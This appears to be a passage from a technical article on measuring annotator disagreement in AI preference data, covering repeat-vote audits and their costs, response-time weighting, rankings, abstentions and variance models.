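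Pandita and colleagues conclude that 1,000 votes or fewer can be enough to account for disagreement, usually with more than ten votes per item. I would not read this as advice to test a chatbot on six conversations, which is all that 500 votes cover at 80 per conversation. System B was noisy everywhere, but a real model may fail on medical questions and do well on the rest, and six conversations could easily miss that failure. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and did not check the results against newly collected data. For full distributions on the same three datasets, their confidence intervals were narrowest with five to seven votes per item, which suggests a design with fewer votes per item.

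These simulations treated every vote as coming from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, drops that assumption. The researchers resampled real ratings in two ways, drawing votes separately for each item or keeping each rater's votes together across items. On the toxicity ratings, where the same raters judged batches of 20 comments, keeping votes together raised the smallest sufficient budget for comparing majority labels from 500 votes to 2,500. The researchers tried only a few budget sizes, so the true increase could be between twofold and tenfold, and some of it may reflect differences between batches. On DICES, with a less noisy system B, 25,000 votes were enough when the researchers ignored who had cast them, but 50,000 were too few when they took the raters into account.

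A developer without rater IDs can do only the first calculation, so its test will look cheaper and more conclusive than it is. The researchers could study only three datasets, partly because public benchmarks often omit the IDs needed for the second calculation.

### A worked budget

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the disagreement on one particular comparison is persistent. Saravanan and colleagues calculated how many votes guarantee the right choice between denoising, personalizing and querying. Let *m* be the margin, meaning the smallest distance between the true values of τ and α and the thresholds for the decision. For *q* comparisons and an error probability of δ, the developer needs, for each comparison:

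- (32/m²) · log(6q/δ) pairs of repeated votes
- (128/m²) · log(6q/δ) single votes
- (2/m²) · log(6q/δ) answers from people who may abstain

The margin in the simulation was 0.13. At that margin, the formulas give about 9,100 repeat pairs, 36,300 single votes and 570 answers with the option to abstain for one comparison at 95% confidence. The total is about 55,000 answers from 46,000 people, more than twice the 17,280 people who produced the whole toxicity dataset.

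These numbers are much larger than necessary because the proof allows for the worst case. The simulation used 512 single votes and at most 64 repeat pairs per question. A rough calculation with normal distributions suggests that about 400 repeat pairs and 400 single votes would determine τ at the same margin, which is still 1,200 votes on one pair of answers.

Auditing a whole dataset is much cheaper. The developer picks 2,000 comparisons that already have one vote each, then asks the same person again and one other person. The repeat votes show how often people contradict themselves, and the other votes show how often two people disagree, each with a standard error of at most 0.011. τ is twice the gap between these rates, so the developer can estimate its average with a standard error of about 0.03 from 4,000 extra votes. In a dataset of 160,000 comparisons, that adds 2.5% to the number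 of votes.

The audit is cheap because chance errors on different comparisons cancel out in the average. Its precision depends on the total number of repeats, not on the size of the dataset. To judge a single comparison, the developer can't use votes on the others without assuming that they are similar. The table compares the cost of several goals, assuming 50 cents per vote.

| Goal | Extra votes | Cost |
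|---|---|---|
| Find people who dissent in the same way across many existing votes | None, if the votes carry IDs | $0 |
| Estimate average persistent disagreement from 2,000 comparisons | 4,000 | $2,000 |
| Check the consistency of 227 annotators with 20 repeats each | 4,540 | $2,270 |
| Diagnose one comparison, rough calculation | 1,200 | $600 |
| Diagnose one comparison, guaranteed | 55,000 | $27,500 |
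| Diagnose 2,000 comparisons separately, rough calculation | 2.4 million | $1.2 million |

An average τ of 0.1 could mean that all comparisons are slightly divisive, or that a few split people into fixed camps while the rest cause no lasting disagreement. Sorting the 2,000 comparisons into ten themes is a reasonable compromise, since 200 repeats per theme still give each rate of self-contradiction a standard error of at most 0.035. The developer should also spread the repeats over many annotators, because if 20 people supplied all of them, the result would depend heavily on how consistent those 20 happened to be.

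Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeating every question would be too expensive for large projects, so they recommend repeating only a small set. They leave open how little testing is enough to improve the data noticeably. This kind of audit needs only a one-time code linking the two votes in each repeat pair, not permanent IDs.

### Response times

Other signals might provide some of the same information without linking votes to annotators. Echenique and colleagues propose recording how long each vote takes, on the theory that people decide faster when they feel more strongly.

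They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions in psychology. While someone compares two answers, their leaning moves up and down at random but drifts toward the answer they prefer. The speed of the drift, *v*, is the difference in reward between the answers. The person votes when the leaning reaches a threshold, +b for one answer or −b for the other. The chance of voting for the first answer is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the average decision time is (b/v) · tanh(bv). Stronger preferences therefore make votes more predictable and, on average, faster.

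Response times can distinguish the two earlier populations in which an edgy answer won 56% of the votes against a bland one. In one, a minority found the edgy answer offensive. That minority takes 0.05 units of time on average and the majority takes 0.24 (with b = 0.5), so votes for the bland answer are about 18% faster than votes for the edgy one. In the other, everyone slightly preferred the edgy answer, and both kinds of vote take equally long.

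To estimate the average reward difference, Echenique and colleagues give each vote a weight that depends on its time *t*, count votes for the second answer as negative, and take the average. For quick votes, the weight is approximately

b/t − 1/b

An indifferent person takes b² units of time on average. A vote that takes that long has a weight of 0.16/b, one that takes half as long 1/b, and one that takes a tenth as long 9/b. Echenique and colleagues prove that the exact weights give the right average for any mix of preferences, even if each person votes only once.

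The developer also has to estimate *b*, which nobody observes. The method uses the very fastest votes, because their rarity depends mainly on how far a leaning has to travel and much less on anyone's preferences. With unlimited data, the developer could then always find the answer with the highest average reward, so the distortion would fall to 1.

All of this assumes that everyone has the same threshold. A cautious annotator waits for more evidence before voting, and the method treats the delay as a sign of a weak preference. If people who read in a second language vote more slowly, their preferences will count for less. Conversely, a careless annotator who clicks without reading appears to have a strong preference. A vote cast in a tenth of the time an indifferent person takes counts almost 60 times as much as one cast in the full time.

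Another difficulty is that two long AI answers can take minutes to read, while the decision itself may take seconds. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjusting for the time spent taking in the options, but this time would vary with the length of the answers and the reader's speed. They also acknowledge that caution may differ between annotators or change over time, and discuss possible corrections.

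Their tests used simulations and choices about money, not AI answers. In simulations that followed the model, the error of the votes-only estimate leveled off as votes accumulated, while the error with response times kept falling. They then estimated the average weight that 98 people gave to money and to waiting, using 13,793 real choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. With 5,000 choices, the direction of the estimate was off by about 4 degrees with response times and between 6 and 7 degrees without them.

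That is a real improvement, but the error was already small, and the task had only two features and very little to read. The researchers also needed linked data to run the test, because they calculated the correct answer by fitting a separate model to each participant's choices. Standard preference datasets for language models don't include response times, so nobody can yet repeat the test on them.

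The method estimates only the average. Response times also give some information about the spread, as the bland and edgy answers show, but we can't tell from one fast vote whether the person would feel as strongly next week.

### Rankings of three or more answers

A developer can also ask each person to rank three answers instead of comparing two. Suppose half of one population ranks three summaries from short to long and the other half ranks them from long to short. In a second population, all six possible orders are equally common. Votes on every pair split 50/50 in both populations, so pairwise votes can't distinguish them. Rankings can, because the first population produces only two of the six orders.

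To get from rankings to hidden types, an analyst needs a model of how people rank. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks a favorite from all the answers, then a favorite from the rest:

P(A, then B, then C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) · e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

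If all pairs split 50/50, a model with a single set of scores must score all three answers equally, so it predicts each of the six possible orders one sixth of the time. A population with only two of these orders must therefore contain more than one type. Chidambaram and colleagues build on this kind of information. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, their method infers the hidden types and trains a model for each at the same time, much as Dawid and Skene's method estimates answers and error rates together.

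Rankings require more reading per question, but OpenAI's labelers ranked up to nine answers for InstructGPT, so the format is practical. A greater weakness is that a ranking links a person's judgments only within one sitting. If everyone preferred short summaries in the morning and long ones at night, the rankings would look the same as if one group always preferred short summaries and another always preferred long ones. Analysts therefore have to assume that each person's type persists. And if someone ranks answers to a hundred prompts, an unlinked dataset doesn't show that the rankings came from one person, so each ranking gives only a weak clue to that person's type.

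### An option to abstain

An abstain button shows when annotators have no preference. In the earlier example, A won 70% of the votes only because people without a preference clicked on the longer answer. With an abstain button, the developer would have seen 10% for A, 30% for B and 60% abstaining. These shares also directly give the quantities in Saravanan and colleagues' theorem, where α is the share of abstentions and μ is A's share minus B's share. Because the developer observes α instead of calculating it from a difference between rates, the guarantee needs only 570 of these answers.

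The button costs nothing, but it reduces the number of votes. If 20% of people abstain, a developer needs 25% more answers to get the same number of votes. Training can still use the abstentions, since *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model to include ties.

Interpreting an abstention is harder. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers. Some people who choose it have no opinion, but others may want to avoid the effort of forming one. Saravanan and colleagues also put ties, refusals and answers that a person finds impossible to compare in a single category. A developer would want to treat these cases differently, for example by rewriting an ambiguous prompt but leaving a true tie alone.

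Abstentions also don't show whether the remaining disagreement is persistent, since nobody in the divided or the uniform population would press the button.

### Mixtures and anchored scores

A developer can identify types of annotator from pooled votes if they know how many types there are and how each type chooses. The simulated coffee drinkers in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* illustrate why this knowledge matters. Suppose one person gives hot, lukewarm and iced coffee weights of 90, 9 and 1, the other gives them weights of 1, 9 and 90, and each chooses a drink with a probability proportional to its weight. Hot then beats lukewarm 91% of the time for the first person and 10% for the second, which averages to about 50%. In the pooled votes, all three pairs look like ties, as they would for someone with no preference.

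A model that assumes there are two drinkers can tell them apart if there are many more temperatures to compare, but we don't know how many types of real annotators there are.

Other methods try to estimate how much opinions of an answer vary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that judgments of an answer follow a normal distribution with mean *r* and standard deviation *s*. The chance that A beats B is then

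Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged, so votes alone can't determine either one.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two anchors, which are quality levels h₁ and h₂, such as "acceptable" and "excellent". If a share q₁ of judgments puts an answer above the lower level and q₂ puts it above the higher one, then

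s = (h₂ − h₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

r = h₁ + s · Φ⁻¹(q₁)

For example, the levels might be 0 and 1. If 84% of judgments put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 69% put it above 0 and 50% put it above 1, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

The researchers report better reward models and better trained language models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But their anchor labels came from other reward models or AI judges, which gave each answer one score. The researchers converted these scores into labels using two cutoffs. The estimated spread may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to predict a machine's score, and better benchmark results don't show that the spread matches disagreement between people.

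Labels from people would solve that problem, but some of the spread in those labels would come from differences in how generously people grade. A developer would need annotator IDs to remove those differences.

### What each signal recovers

The table summarizes what each signal can reveal if its assumptions hold and the votes carry no IDs.

| Signal | Average | Spread | Types | A person's subgroup | Main assumption |
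|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response times | Yes | Not estimated | No | No | Everyone has the same decision threshold |
| Rankings of three or more | Yes, from the types | Yes, from the types | Yes | No | People rank according to a known model |
| Abstentions | Direction only | No | Only the share without a preference | No | People abstain only when they have no preference |
| Mixtures | Yes, from the types | Yes, from the types | Yes | No | The number of types and their choice rule are known |
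| Anchored scores | Yes | Yes, including wavering | No | No | Judgments are normally distributed and the levels mean the same to everyone |

Without annotator identities, a mixture model can estimate the probability that a particular vote or ranking came from a certain type of annotator, but it can't be used to link one person's votes and determine that this person belongs to a minority. A developer may learn that 20% of annotators want shorter answers but be unable to find them, ask them why, or check whether the same people object to the model's jokes.

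An analyst can't use any of these signals to find out whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted, or whether an unusual vote came from a careful dissenter or someone who is careless on every item. The signals also don't show how many people contributed to a result, which determines how much to trust it.

Several assumptions in the table concern personal habits, such as how cautiously someone decides, how readily they abstain and how generously they grade. A developer with linked votes could estimate these habits and correct for them. In the food-choice experiment by Sun and colleagues, response times improved predictions for new people, but the model's data identified which times came from the same person. Response times and abstentions would probably be more useful alongside an annotator ID than in place of one.
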